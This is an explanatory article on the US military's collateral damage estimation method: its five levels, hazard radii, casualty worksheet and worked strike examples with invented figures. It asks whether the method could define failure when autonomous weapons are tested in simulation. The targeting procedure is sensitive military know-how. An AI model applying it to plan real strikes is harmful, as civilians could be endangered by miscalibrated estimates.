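# Collateral damage estimation as a test standard for autonomous weapons

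## What is collateral damage estimation, and why consider it for testing autonomous weapons?

Collateral damage estimation (CDE) is the United States military's procedure for estimating, before a strike, the harm to civilians and civilian property near the target. Analysts use it before many air and artillery attacks, and the result helps determine how senior a commander must be to approve the attack. The rules are in an instruction, CJCSI 3160.01, issued by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. They consist largely of numbered steps, tables of hazard distances and a worksheet for expected casualties. Although the rules were not written for this purpose, engineers might also use rules of this kind to define what counts as a failure when they test an autonomous weapon in simulation.

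### The testing problem

Engineers cannot test an autonomous system in every situation it will meet. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* that such systems may be too complex for formal verification, a mathematical proof that the system always behaves correctly, and that real-world trials during development may be dangerous. Engineers therefore usually test in simulation. In each simulated run of a scenario, the tester sets the starting conditions and the disturbances (weather, sensor noise, other traffic), lets the system act, and records everything that happens until the end.

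A well-built system fails rarely, so thousands of random test runs may reveal no failures. In falsification, testers deliberately search the possible scenarios for one in which the system violates a stated requirement. Corso and colleagues describe it alongside two related tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Falsification is now textbook material, and Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues teach it in *Algorithms for Validation* as one of several techniques within a common framework.

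A requirement is a rule that the system must obey, and a failure condition is its counterpart: a precise statement that is true of a run exactly when the run counts as a failure. Most methods also use a margin, a number for how far the run is from violating the requirement, which turns negative once the violation occurs. In the notation of *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), slightly simplified, the task is to

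$$\text{find } \sigma \in \mathcal{L}(\Sigma) \text{ such that } \rho_\varphi(\sigma) < 0,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(\Sigma)$ is the set of runs that the system $\Sigma$ can produce and $\rho_\varphi(\sigma)$ is the margin by which the run $\sigma$ meets the requirement $\varphi$. Suppose a missile must land within ten metres of its aimpoint. The margin is ten minus the miss distance in metres, so a miss of seven metres scores 3 and a miss of twelve scores −2. The second run is a counterexample, and the engineers can take it away and study it.

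Testing cannot start until someone has written the requirement in a form that a computer can check. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) lists this among the preconditions for a meaningful test, and says the requirement could be a formula in temporal logic, which is a notation for what must hold at which times, or an unambiguously ordered set of rules. The requirement is easy to write for many systems. According to *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024), research on falsification has typically used very simple scenarios, including adaptive cruise control, aircraft avoiding one another and an insulin pump. In cases like these, the tester can detect failure from a physical quantity, such as the gap to the car in front or the separation between two aircraft.

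"The strike endangered too many civilians" is too vague to use as a failure condition, unlike "the vehicle collided." It doesn't specify whether a person is endangered only when a fragment hits them or already when they stand where one might, and if the latter, at what probability. It also doesn't specify whether to count the people who were actually in the building or those a careful planner would have expected there, or what to compare that number with to decide whether it is too many. Two testers who settled these questions for themselves would fail different runs, and neither could show that the other was wrong. An existing military standard would at least supply answers that commanders already use.

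### Weapons that choose their targets

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in the directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also covers semi-autonomous functions. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The difference is who picks the target, which matters here because CDE begins with a target that somebody has already picked.

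The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is hard to draw in practice, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* shows. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and attack radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, arguably already met the definition of an autonomous weapon. The Altius drones of the American company Anduril can reportedly fly a whole mission unaided, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. The same machine may therefore be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how a military uses it. The definitions are also under revision, as a 2026 White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon is reorganising at a similar pace. On 2 December 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term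 deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed only two months earlier.

### Who makes the estimate, and when

The military plans strikes in a six-phase loop called the joint targeting cycle. Commanders set objectives, staff develop and rank targets, planners analyse which weapons could achieve the desired effect, a commander decides whether to approve the attack, forces plan and carry out the mission, and staff assess the result. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, a November 2009 briefing by the Joint Staff, places CDE in the third phase, alongside the choice of weapon. The estimate is therefore made after the target has been nominated and vetted but before the commander approves the attack.

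The best public source on the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, whose fullest public edition dates from 2015. Certified analysts make a formal estimate, typically in an operations centre. If the target may disappear before they can finish, someone nearer the fighting makes a field estimate instead, usually by voice. This may be an aircrew, a forward observer for the artillery, or a controller on the ground who directs aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase risk, and want at least one certified analyst in the chain that approves the strike.

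The procedure covers conventional bombs, missiles, artillery and mortars. It does not apply to nuclear weapons or cyber operations, and commanders need not use it for direct-fire weapons such as tank guns, machine guns and aircraft cannon of up to 105 millimetres. Those weapons endanger bystanders more through the scatter of their rounds than through the explosion of any single round.

### The five basic questions

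In its most basic form, according to the instruction, the method comes down to five questions that need answers before any attack. In plain words they are:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected sites or other collateral objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using this one, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
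4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Is the harm excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and must a higher commander take the decision?

Positive identification means reasonable certainty that the object of the attack is a legitimate military target. In the 2009 briefing, this question was worded "Can I PID the object I want to affect?", PID being the military's abbreviation for positive identification. The Joint Chiefs rewrote it in 2015 to make clear that identification is not primarily the analyst's job. The analyst now confirms that somebody has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The rest of the estimate does not correct an error in that identification. According to a footnote in the 2015 text, operational feedback indicated that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. A test that borrowed only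 the later questions would therefore miss what was then the most common cause of such incidents.

A collateral object is any civilian or protected person, building or place that is not the target but that the strike could harm. This includes people whom the enemy has forced to act as human shields. The analyst also considers whether the strike could release a toxic cloud, for instance by breaching a chemical works. To find collateral objects, the analyst takes a hazard distance from a table and checks the area within that distance of the target, repeating the check with finer assumptions over as many as four levels of analysis. Setting the fuze so that the bomb bursts underground, or moving the aimpoint, might spare a collateral object. If no such change is enough, the analyst calculates expected casualties at a fifth level, and a limit in the rules of engagement determines whether the strike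 needs more senior approval.

These middle questions appeal to testers because a simulator already has the positions, the weapon and the buildings, and could answer much of them by measuring and looking up values in tables. Part of the last question, whether a strike must go to a higher commander, can be answered by comparing a number with a limit. The other part is whether the harm is excessive, which depends on what the attack would gain, and no table in the instruction gives a value for that.

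The word "excessive" comes from the law of war, which prohibits attacks that a commander expects to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the concrete and direct military advantage. CDE informs the commander's judgment about proportionality but does not replace it, and the Joint Chiefs say the method does not increase or limit anyone's rights and obligations under the law.

### Editions, and what the public can read

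The procedure is at least as old as a manual of 31 August 2007 on estimating collateral damage and casualties from conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) cancelled that manual and merged its contents with a separate policy on no-strike lists, the registers of hospitals, schools, places of worship and similar sites that forces must not attack. A revision followed in October 2012 and another, edition B, on 11 December 2015. Edition B drew on lessons from the campaigns in Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya and against the Islamic State. (The numbering invites mistakes. The 2007 manual is CJCSM 3160.01B and the 2015 instruction is CJCSI 3160.01B.)

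The trade publication Defense Daily has described a later edition, C, as classified guidance used by the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites edition E, dated 31 July 2024. No public text of edition E has been found, so any account of the detailed rules describes them as of 2015 unless a newer document confirms that they still apply. The syllabus confirms some of the outline, since its lessons still run from Level 1 to Level 5 under nearly the same names.

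The government released the 2009 edition to the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil-rights group, and a Pentagon website now carries the 2015 edition, even though its release notice still reads "not approved for public release". A technical group on munitions effectiveness produces the tables of hazard distances every year, but keeps them behind a password on a classified network. An outside researcher can therefore write a rule such as "no collateral object within distance *R* of the aimpoint" but has to invent a value for *R*, while a government test team could use the real one.

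### Use by allies

Several allied militaries teach the same method. The Joint Targeting School lists schoolhouses in France, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, and one that NATO runs in England, all of which use the American course materials. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), published by CICDE, the French armed forces' joint centre for concepts and doctrine, describes a method that also has five levels and is "totally interoperable" with the American and NATO one. In French doctrine, the strategic level sets the acceptable risk to civilians for each theatre, with 0.1, 1 and 10 percent given as examples. The European External Action Service's *Avoiding and Minimizing Collateral Damage in EU-led Military Operations Concept* (2016) includes a methodology that the Service's staff developed from parts of a January 2011 NATO text. It recommends that each operation use one standard method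 even where member states have their own policies. A test built on the American procedure would therefore be familiar to many other armed forces, though they might want to change its risk limits.

### A quasi-formal procedure

"Quasi-formal" is a fair description of rules like these. They are formal in that two analysts with the same inputs should reach the same result, and the military takes steps to ensure this. Level 1 alone has eight steps in a fixed order. The 2009 edition named two authorised software tools. By 2015, the munitions group was responsible for validating the tools and methods behind the hazard distances and for accrediting software that estimates how much walls and buildings shield people from a blast.

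The Joint Targeting School's course in collateral damage estimation takes about 40 hours over five days, including 12 hours of practical exercises, and students need a SECRET clearance to attend. They must score 80 percent on both a practical and a written examination, and anyone who fails either has to repeat the whole course. Students have 90 minutes for the practical examination if they use an electronic worksheet and 105 if they use a calculator. The lesson on automated tools comes only after the examinations. A method that people can carry out with a calculator and a set of tables is already fairly close to a computer program. Graduates must make accurate estimates under supervision at their own unit before they may make them for real operations, and under the 2015 rules they must recertify if they go twelve months without practice.

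The "quasi" refers to both the procedure's inputs and the standing of its result. Analysts may disregard a building only if it is clearly uninhabitable, such as a roofless shed, and someone has to judge that from an image. The test data, combat observations and computer models behind the tables all have some variability. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore warn analysts and commanders not to treat the resulting values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". They also tell commanders that other considerations may outweigh the estimate, and that it should not be the sole reason for delaying fire on a lawful target. A high estimate calls for further analysis or a more senior decision-maker but does not forbid the strike, so a high estimate alone does not mean that a simulated attack has failed the test.

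## How does the procedure rate a strike as low or high risk?

At each of Levels 1 to 4, a strike is rated low risk if the area around the target contains no collateral objects, and the analysis can then stop. Otherwise, the strike is provisionally rated high risk and goes on to a later level, where narrower assumptions about the weapon usually shrink the area. Only the casualty estimate at Level 5 can produce a final rating of high.

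When a strike is rated low risk, whatever the analyst assumed about the weapon becomes a restriction on the attack. If the area was small enough only for a guided bomb that bursts underground, the crew must use that kind of bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this as a balance between risks to civilians, the mission and friendly forces. A restriction that protects civilians can increase the other two risks, for instance if a bomb that bursts underground does less damage to the target. The analyst can therefore stop at the first low-risk rating. The method finds an attack that meets the limit, which may not be the attack that would harm the fewest people.

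### The radius and the hazard area

The collateral effects radius is the greatest distance at which a weapon, used by a given method, can cause harm above the limit for the level being assessed. It includes an allowance for errors in aiming and in locating the target. The collateral hazard area is everything within that distance of the point or line the analyst measures from. For a single aimpoint, the area is a circle. For a building or compound, the analyst measures outwards from its outline, and for a group of bombs or shells, from the edge of the zone where they will land.

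If $R$ is the radius and $d$ is the distance from that point or line to the nearest collateral object, the call is

$$\text{low if } R \le d, \qquad \text{high if } R > d.$$

An object exactly on the boundary therefore counts as outside.

At Levels 1 to 3, a person beyond the radius must have less than a 10 percent probability of a serious wound from the weapon's main hazard, such as fragments. This limit is defined for a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform. A serious wound is one that incapacitates the person and needs treatment at a medical facility.

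This limit applies to each person separately. If 20 people stand just beyond the boundary and each has a 9 percent chance of a serious wound, the expected number of serious wounds is 1.8, but the procedure still rates the strike as low risk. A chart in the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing lists "no" for casualties at each of Levels 1 to 4. The limits do not guarantee that there will be none, although cautious assumptions in the tables should usually make the real risk smaller than the limit.

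At Level 4 the limit concerns buildings, and the 2015 text defines it in two ways. The overview gives it as less than 1 percent fractional structural damage from blast, which restricts how much of a building the blast may damage. The appendices give it as less than 1 percent *probability* of fractional structural damage, which restricts how likely any such damage may be. A tester who wanted to calculate blast damage directly in a simulator would have to choose between these definitions, but an analyst who reads a radius from a table does not.

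The allowance for error has two parts. Circular error 90, or CE90, is the radius of a circle around the aimpoint within which 90 percent of weapons should land. Target location error 90, or TLE90, is the radius of a circle around the target's recorded coordinates that contains its true position 90 percent of the time. The total error is

$$\text{TE90} = \sqrt{\text{CE90}^2 + \text{TLE90}^2}.$$

If the CE90 is 6 metres and the TLE90 is 8 metres, the total error is √(36 + 64) = 10 metres. This is less than the sum of 14 metres because two independent errors are rarely both large and in the same direction.

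The munitions group that produces the tables combines this total error with the distance over which the warhead's effects exceed the limit. The 2015 text does not give the formula, but the natural reading is that the two are added. For a warhead with a harmful distance of 30 metres and a total error of 10 metres, the radius would then be 40 metres. If the warhead lands within 10 metres of the target, as it should nine times in ten, its harmful effects stay inside the 40-metre circle. One in ten lands farther away, and some will land closer to the civilians.

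A circle simplifies a warhead's effects. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, weapon tests show that most lethal effects occur ahead of the burst, in the half of the circle towards which the warhead was travelling. A circle drawn at the greatest hazard distance therefore includes ground behind the burst, where the danger is smaller. The danger also fades gradually with distance, but the rule treats a house one metre inside the boundary the same as a house next door to the target. Using a circle lets the analyst draw the area without knowing the direction of attack, which the crew may have to change at the last minute.

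The current edition appears to keep this part of the method. The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course has a lesson on what makes up a radius and how to mitigate weapon effects, and students still use the radius tables. The syllabus does not list the limits, so the 10 percent and 1 percent figures are from 2015.

### Level 1: any conventional weapon

At Level 1 the analyst assumes only that the weapon is conventional. A single radius covers almost every such weapon in the American inventory, so this hazard area is the largest, and it is also the area that the analyst searches for collateral objects. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex part of the method, since every later level relies on the information gathered here. Its eight steps are:

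1. Confirm that someone has positively identified the target. If nobody has, the process stops.
2. Mark the target's location and outline on an image, and establish what each part of it is for.
3. Confirm that it is a valid military target under the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. If it is not, the process stops.
4. Check whether the target is dual-use, meaning that it also serves civilians or that civilians run it. A dual-use target always goes to Level 5.
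5. Draw the Level 1 hazard area.
6. Identify the collateral objects and human shields inside that area.
7. Check whether the target, or anything near it, could release a chemical, biological or radioactive plume.
8. Check whether the attack could do widespread, long-term or severe harm to public health or the environment, for instance through flooding or an uncontrollable fire.

Analysts normally search for collateral objects in overhead images. If the analyst has no image less than 90 days old, the commander must be told about the additional risk. The analyst also has to look for objects that are not on the no-strike list, because a school or clinic may be missing from it.

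Sites that could release a plume include refineries, fertiliser plants and paper mills. If the target is such a site, a specialist agency must model the release and the case goes to Level 5. If the site is only near the target, the analyst first works through the later levels to find a weapon whose effects will not reach it. If there is one, nobody has to model a release, but the graphic for the commander must carry a warning box in case the weapon goes astray. The same rules apply to floods, fires and other environmental hazards.

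Level 1 therefore has outcomes other than a low or high rating. An unidentified or unlawful target receives no rating. A dual-use target needs a casualty estimate even if there is nothing else nearby, because civilians may be inside it.

The procedure rates a strike as low risk if someone has identified a valid target, the target is neither dual-use nor hazardous in itself, and the area contains no collateral objects or human shields. The force may then use any conventional weapon, except for the few listed in the table, without tactical restrictions.

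### Level 2: any precision weapon

At Level 2 the analyst assumes a precision-guided weapon, one that steers itself towards its target, without yet choosing which. There is one radius for weapons with a single warhead and another for cluster weapons, which scatter many small bomblets. Each is the largest radius for any precision weapon of that type, again with listed exceptions. If the area is clear at that distance, it is also clear for weapons of that type with smaller radii. Unguided bombs and artillery have no Level 2, so the analyst takes them straight to Level 3.

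The analyst can measure from the target's outline or from the aimpoints, the places where the weapons are meant to hit. Early in planning, before anyone has chosen aimpoints, the analyst draws the area around the target's whole outline. If that rates the strike as high risk, the analyst can measure from each planned aimpoint instead. For a barracks 100 metres long with one aimpoint at its centre, this brings the boundary in by 50 metres at each end, which may be enough to leave out a neighbouring house. If the target needs several weapons, the whole target gets the result for its most restrictive aimpoint.

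A strike rated low risk at Level 2 may use only precision weapons, either single-warhead or cluster, depending on which radius the analyst used. In 2009, Level 2 also included a check on the target's size, which the Joint Chiefs removed in the 2015 edition.

### Level 3: a given warhead and fuze

At Level 3 the analyst specifies the warhead and the fuze, which determines when the warhead explodes. For each precision warhead, the table gives an "unmitigated" radius for a burst on the surface or in the air. Some warheads can also explode after they are completely buried or inside a substantial structure, which means a building with thick walls and few openings. These have a second, "mitigated" radius.

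The two radii measure different dangers. In a surface or air burst, the main danger is usually fragments of the weapon. In a buried burst, the soil absorbs most of those fragments, and the danger is the earth that the explosion throws out of the crater. If the weapon bursts inside a building, the danger is pieces of the building.

If the analyst rates the strike low risk, the force may use only a precision weapon carrying that warhead or one with a smaller radius. If the analyst used the mitigated radius, the crew must also set a delay fuze.

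For an unguided bomb, the analyst specifies the aircraft type as well as the warhead, and cannot use a delay fuze to reduce the radius at this level. When an aircraft drops several unguided bombs together, the analyst must also state the direction of approach, because it determines the orientation of the impact zone on the ground.

For artillery and mortars, the analyst specifies the gun, shell, fuze, range, pattern of impacts and how the crew will aim. Crews may fire on calculated data or let an observer correct their fire round by round. Observer-corrected fire carries more risk of collateral damage because some rounds serve only to mark or adjust the aim, and because the target location error is much larger. If the strike is rated low risk, the crew must keep to all of these choices.

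The next step after a high rating depends on whether the civilians are indoors or outdoors. If an outdoor collateral object, such as a market or sports ground, lies inside the Level 3 area, the case must go to Level 5. This holds even if the Level 4 result is low, because the Level 4 limit concerns blast damage to buildings, not the safety of people in the open. If the area also contains buildings, the analyst still completes Level 4 to find weapon settings that would protect the people inside them.

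A precision-weapon strike rated high risk at Level 3 also normally skips Level 4 and goes straight to Level 5 if the mission requires a surface or air burst. A few warheads are exempt from this rule because their fragments pose negligible danger.

### Level 4: the nearby building as well

At Level 4 the analyst also considers what the nearby buildings are made of. The table for precision weapons gives each warhead a separate radius for each type of structure, based on how well the structure resists blast. If the analyst cannot determine the type, they use an "unknown" category with an average value.

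Bombs must now burst inside the target building or completely below ground, apart from the listed exceptions. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that the earth or walls will absorb most fragments and that civilians are indoors, where they have some further protection. The remaining danger is that the blast will damage the building around them. The limit for buildings is meant to protect people, because the Joint Chiefs assume that collapsing structures and debris cause most injuries indoors.

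Analysts assume that civilians are indoors because they cannot predict where individual passers-by will be. They must still include crowds they could have foreseen, such as spectators at a football match or drivers in rush-hour traffic, in the Level 5 estimate.

Analysts usually compare the radius with the distance to the nearest building, but this can mislead if buildings differ greatly in strength. Suppose a concrete block stands 50 metres from the aimpoint and a mud-brick house stands 70 metres from it, and the radius is 40 metres for concrete and 75 for mud brick (figures invented for illustration). The strike rates as low risk if the analyst uses the concrete block, which is nearer, but high risk if the analyst uses the mud-brick house, because only the house is within its radius. The Joint Chiefs allow the analyst to use the nearest building, use the weakest, or assess each separately.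 They ask the analyst to choose the method that best reflects the situation, use it consistently, and tell the commander its assumptions. A computer version would have to fix this choice in advance, or two programs could rate the same strike differently.

For raised canals, the analyst uses the radius for unknown structures and can still rate the strike as low risk if the canal lies only in the outer half of the area. Weapons below the 500-pound class need no canal analysis.

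A low-risk rating at Level 4 restricts the force to a specific warhead, or a precision warhead with a smaller radius, usually with a delay fuze. The Joint Chiefs strongly discourage unguided bombs and artillery at this level and reserve them for when no precision weapon is available. Level 4 does not permit cluster weapons. Commanders typically do not authorise Level 4 for the quick field estimates that aircrews and observers make, which makes sense because identifying building types takes a lot of time and intelligence.

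### Five ways to reduce the hazard

The instruction lists five mitigation techniques. Levels 3 and 4 already include one of them, the delay fuze, which reduces fragments and blast by making the weapon burst underground or inside the target. The delay fuze may also make the attack ineffective if the target has to be hit by an explosion above ground, so the analyst has to consult the weapons planner before relying on it.

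A proximity fuze makes the weapon burst in the air. This reduces blast damage and debris and removes the risk that the weapon will penetrate a house before exploding, but it spreads fragments more effectively over anyone outdoors. The Joint Chiefs recommend it for artillery at Level 4, where they assume that civilians are under cover. A delay fuze is not an alternative because artillery shells cannot bury themselves completely before exploding.

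The direction of attack matters because a warhead does most of its harm ahead of itself and unguided weapons tend to fall long or short rather than to one side. Attacking parallel to a row of houses, or away from it, is therefore safer for the people inside than attacking towards it. An analyst who recommends a direction should try to give the crew a range of headings at least 30 degrees wide. In the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing, the direction of attack was one of the restrictions that came with Level 4. By 2015 it had become an optional recommendation for precision weapons, partly because enemy air defences may make the recommended approach impractical.

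Shielding means that something solid, such as another building, a wall or thick vegetation, stands between the aimpoint and the civilians. Analysts use it mainly to adjust the casualty estimate at Level 5. The last technique is to move the aimpoint away from the collateral object. Analysts should consider this after a high-risk rating at Level 4, before estimating casualties. Both techniques depend on the layout of the target, so the tabulated radii include neither.

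### A worked example

Suppose the target is a weapons store that only the enemy's military uses. Somebody has positively identified it, the rules of engagement allow the attack, and there are no chemical or environmental hazards. The nearest collateral object is an inhabited house 60 metres from the aimpoint, and nobody is outdoors. The radii below are invented because the real ones are not public.

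| Level | What the analyst assumes | Invented radius | House at 60 m | Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | 400 m | Inside | High |
| 2 | Any precision weapon with a single warhead | 250 m | Inside | High |
| 3 | A chosen warhead, surface burst | 200 m | Inside | High |
| 3 | The same warhead, delay fuze | 90 m | Inside | High |
| 4 | The same warhead and delay fuze, and this type of house | 40 m | Outside | Low |

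Levels 3 and 4 measure different harms for the same bomb and the same house, at the same distance. The 90-metre radius at Level 3 concerns debris that could seriously wound someone standing outside, and the 40-metre radius at Level 4 concerns blast damage to the house. The low rating therefore depends on the assumption that everyone is indoors. It restricts the crew to a precision weapon with that warhead, or one with a smaller radius, and to a burst inside the store or underground. The method does not cover explosions of the munitions in the store, so the rating leaves them out.

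Small changes to the scene can alter the result. An open-air market 80 metres from the aimpoint, twice the Level 4 radius, would still be inside the 90-metre area and would send the case to Level 5. At 100 metres the market would make no difference if the crew used the delay fuze. If the mission required a surface burst, the 200-metre radius would apply and the house alone would send the case to Level 5.

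Now suppose there is no market and the house is 35 metres from the aimpoint. Level 4 gives a high call, because the 40-metre radius reaches past the house. If the store is large enough, the planner can move the aimpoint 5 metres directly away from the house and still destroy the target. The call is then low, because the house is 40 metres from the aimpoint, which equals the radius.

### How cautious the radii are

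Several choices lengthen the tabulated distances. The munitions group rounds them up. For a precision warhead, it uses the error of the least accurate guidance system available for that warhead, so a crew with better guidance has an extra margin. Each Level 2 radius comes from the largest weapon of its type, and the figures for cluster weapons are based on the widest pattern of bomblets that operational conditions are likely to produce.

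Some values, however, are averages rather than worst cases. The radii for unguided bombs use the mean error for each type of aircraft, and the radius for an unknown building is an average, so it may be too short for a weak one. A bigger gap is debris thrown by blast. In 2015 the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that its effects "have not been characterized", although operations had shown it to be a significant danger to civilians.

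The munitions group has since worked on this problem. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) reports on the group every year. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program* for fiscal year 2022 describes tests with munitions buried in soil and explosions inside buildings. It also describes how the group updated the radius tables with new data to reduce their margins of error. The group also added radii for weapons that explode near or on contact with a surface. A year later, DOT&E reported that the table updates were complete.

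The tests continued in fiscal 2025, when the group set off a munition beneath a two-storey building and studied underground explosions that do not break through to the surface. According to DOT&E's report for that year, the group uses such data to improve its predictions of cratering, flying soil, ground shock and building debris. These are the main hazards when a crew uses a delay fuze. The group also updated its estimation software to match edition E of the instruction. A test that used the real radii would need to record which year's tables they came from, because the same simulated strike could be high risk under one year's tables and low risk under the next.

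A simulation study indexed with *Modeling and simulation for collateral damage estimation in combat* gives a reason to doubt the limit for blast damage. It modelled a 2,000-pound bomb near a hypothetical reinforced-concrete apartment building, varying the force of the blast and the strength of the structure. The results were sensitive to both, and the study concluded that the existing method may not be conservative. Because it covers only one bomb and one building, it cannot show that the radii in the tables are too short overall, but it does cast doubt on Level 4, where the method permits attacks closest to inhabited buildings. There is a stronger case that the radii are cautious for aiming error and fragments, at least with precision weapons, than for blast damage and debris.

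### Moving targets

For a moving target, the procedure uses the distance between the target and the nearest collateral object when the weapon detonates. If that distance is at least as long as the radius, the procedure rates the strike as low risk at that level. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assume that the weapon will keep correcting its course as the target manoeuvres, and that its total error will not be much larger than against a stationary target.

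The analyst has to predict this distance before the attack, based on the delay between clearance and launch, the weapon's flight time, and the target's speed and possible turns. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers 300 metres while a bomb falls for 20 seconds, so a truck that is outside a village when the crew releases the bomb could be inside it when the bomb explodes.

Analysts may therefore measure the radius outwards from the collateral objects along the likely route instead of from the target. A strike inside those areas would be high risk, and a strike on the stretches of road between them would be low risk. With the invented figures above, a surface burst within 200 metres of a house would be high risk. Exploding the bomb inside the truck would not reduce that distance to 90 metres, because a moving target does not count as a substantial structure that can absorb fragments.

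To rate a strike as low risk, the analyst must have "reasonable confidence" that the target will be far enough from every collateral object when the weapon detonates. The Joint Chiefs ask for appropriate caution in that judgment but give no probability, so anyone who wanted a computer to apply the rule before launch would have to choose one.

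## How are casualties estimated, and who may approve the strike?

At Level 5 the analyst estimates how many civilians in the hazard area the attack will kill or injure, rather than whether any are there. Under the 2015 rules, the analyst then compared that number with a limit set for the operation, called the casualty cut-off value. If the estimate exceeded the limit, the decision normally went to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Pentagon dropped the limit from its doctrine in 2018, so the comparison described below follows the 2015 rules.

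### What sends a case to Level 5

A case reaches Level 5 if the earlier levels could not produce a low call, or if Level 1 found a dual-use target, human shields, or a toxic or environmental hazard that the planner cannot avoid. Dual-use targets are often power stations, fuel facilities or media centres. The analyst counts civilians inside as casualties even if the rules of engagement permit an attack on the building, and assumes everyone inside is a civilian unless there is more specific intelligence.

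When there are human shields, the analyst must judge why they are there. American policy treats people who deliberately stand in the line of fire as taking part in the fighting, so the analyst leaves them out of the estimate. The estimate does include people whom the enemy has forced or tricked into being there, and people whose reasons are unknown. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend studying people's daily movements to tell the groups apart.

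A case can also reach Level 5 with nobody at risk. If every available weapon would damage a power line that supplies civilians, the case is rated "5 Low" even when nothing else is nearby. A case that reaches Level 5 keeps that label however low the estimate is, to warn the commander that the attack carries a significant risk of collateral damage.

### The formula

The analyst fills in one line of a worksheet for each collateral object that the weapon's effects could reach, leaving out any that a wall or another building shields. The estimate for each object is

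$$\text{casualty estimate} = \frac{\text{affected square feet}}{1{,}000} \times \text{population density} \times \text{casualty factor}.$$

The analyst finds the affected area by multiplying the building's length, width and number of floors by the fraction of the building inside the hazard area, rounded to the nearest 5 percent. The population density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet. The casualty factor is the share of those people whom the attack will probably kill or injure.

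The analyst adds up the lines, then adds the number of human shields, counting each as a whole casualty. The analyst also adds any estimate from a specialist agency, such as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency for toxic plumes or the Naval Oceanographic Office for flooding. The total is rounded up to a whole number only at the end. Three houses with estimates of 1.2 each give 3.6, which becomes 4, whereas rounding each house separately would give 6.

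A casualty estimate includes both deaths and injuries. The fourth basic question in the Joint Staff's 2009 briefing is how many civilians the attack will leave "injured or killed", and the 2015 glossary defines a casualty broadly enough to cover both. Press accounts often describe the cut-off value as a limit on deaths, which would be looser than the actual limit. A simulator that counted only deaths would produce a different number from the worksheet.

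### How many people are in the building?

The densities come from a table that each regional command keeps for the countries it covers, using data from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a government research centre. A command may use several tables for one country if living conditions vary. The table lists more than two dozen kinds of place, including village houses, apartment blocks, schools, restaurants, warehouses and stadiums. The public edition of the instruction includes only the blank form.

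Each kind of place has three population densities, for day, night and "episodic events" such as religious holidays. Commands use local habits to decide when day ends and night begins. If they cannot, day runs from first light to last light, as defined by nautical twilight. The figures are based on standard maximum densities, which should raise the estimate.

A table entry describes a typical school or house, but the actual building beside the target may be empty or full of displaced families. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore let analysts replace the table's figure with one based on surveillance or information from a commander on the ground. The refined estimate remains valid only while somebody keeps that information current and the target stays positively identified.

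### The two casualty factors

The casualty factor can only be 1.0 or 0.25. For an outdoor place such as a market, it is 1.0 if any part of the place lies inside the Level 3 area. The analyst then expects everyone in the affected part to become a casualty.

For buildings, the analyst halves the radius to get an inner circle and an outer ring. If any part of the building is inside the inner circle, the factor is 1.0. If part of the building is in the outer ring but none is in the inner circle, the factor is 0.25, or one person in four. The analyst halves the Level 4 radius for artillery and for bombs that burst underground or inside the target, and a Level 3 radius for bombs that burst on the surface or in the air.

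A dual-use target always has a factor of 1.0. The analyst applies it to the part of the building within the Level 3 radius for a surface burst, even if the bomb has a delay fuze, because no wall shields people inside the target from the fragments.

The factors make the estimate easy to calculate by hand, but they drop by three quarters at a line halfway out, where real danger does not fall so abruptly. As a result, the estimate jumps when a building crosses that line.

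### The weapons store again

If the inhabited house in the weapons store example were 25 metres from the aimpoint, inside the invented Level 4 radius of 40 metres, Level 4 would give a high call. This version of the example assumes that no smaller warhead would destroy the store, and that the store is too small for the planner to move the aimpoint the 15 metres needed.

The house measures 30 by 40 feet and has two floors, which makes 2,400 square feet. All of it lies between 20 and 40 metres from the aimpoint, so the whole floor area counts and the factor is 0.25. With invented densities of 5 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day, the estimates are

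$$\text{night: } 2.4 \times 5 \times 0.25 = 3, \qquad \text{day: } 2.4 \times 2 \times 0.25 = 1.2 \rightarrow 2.$$

Suppose the cut-off value is 2. An estimate equal to the cut-off still counts as low, so the daytime attack is within the limit and the night attack is not. The result is 5 Low with the restriction "Day attack only", plus the Level 4 restrictions on warhead and fuze.

At 19 metres, part of the house would be inside the inner circle, so the factor would rise to 1.0. The estimates would then be 12 at night and 5 by day. Both are above the cut-off, so the call would not be low at any hour.

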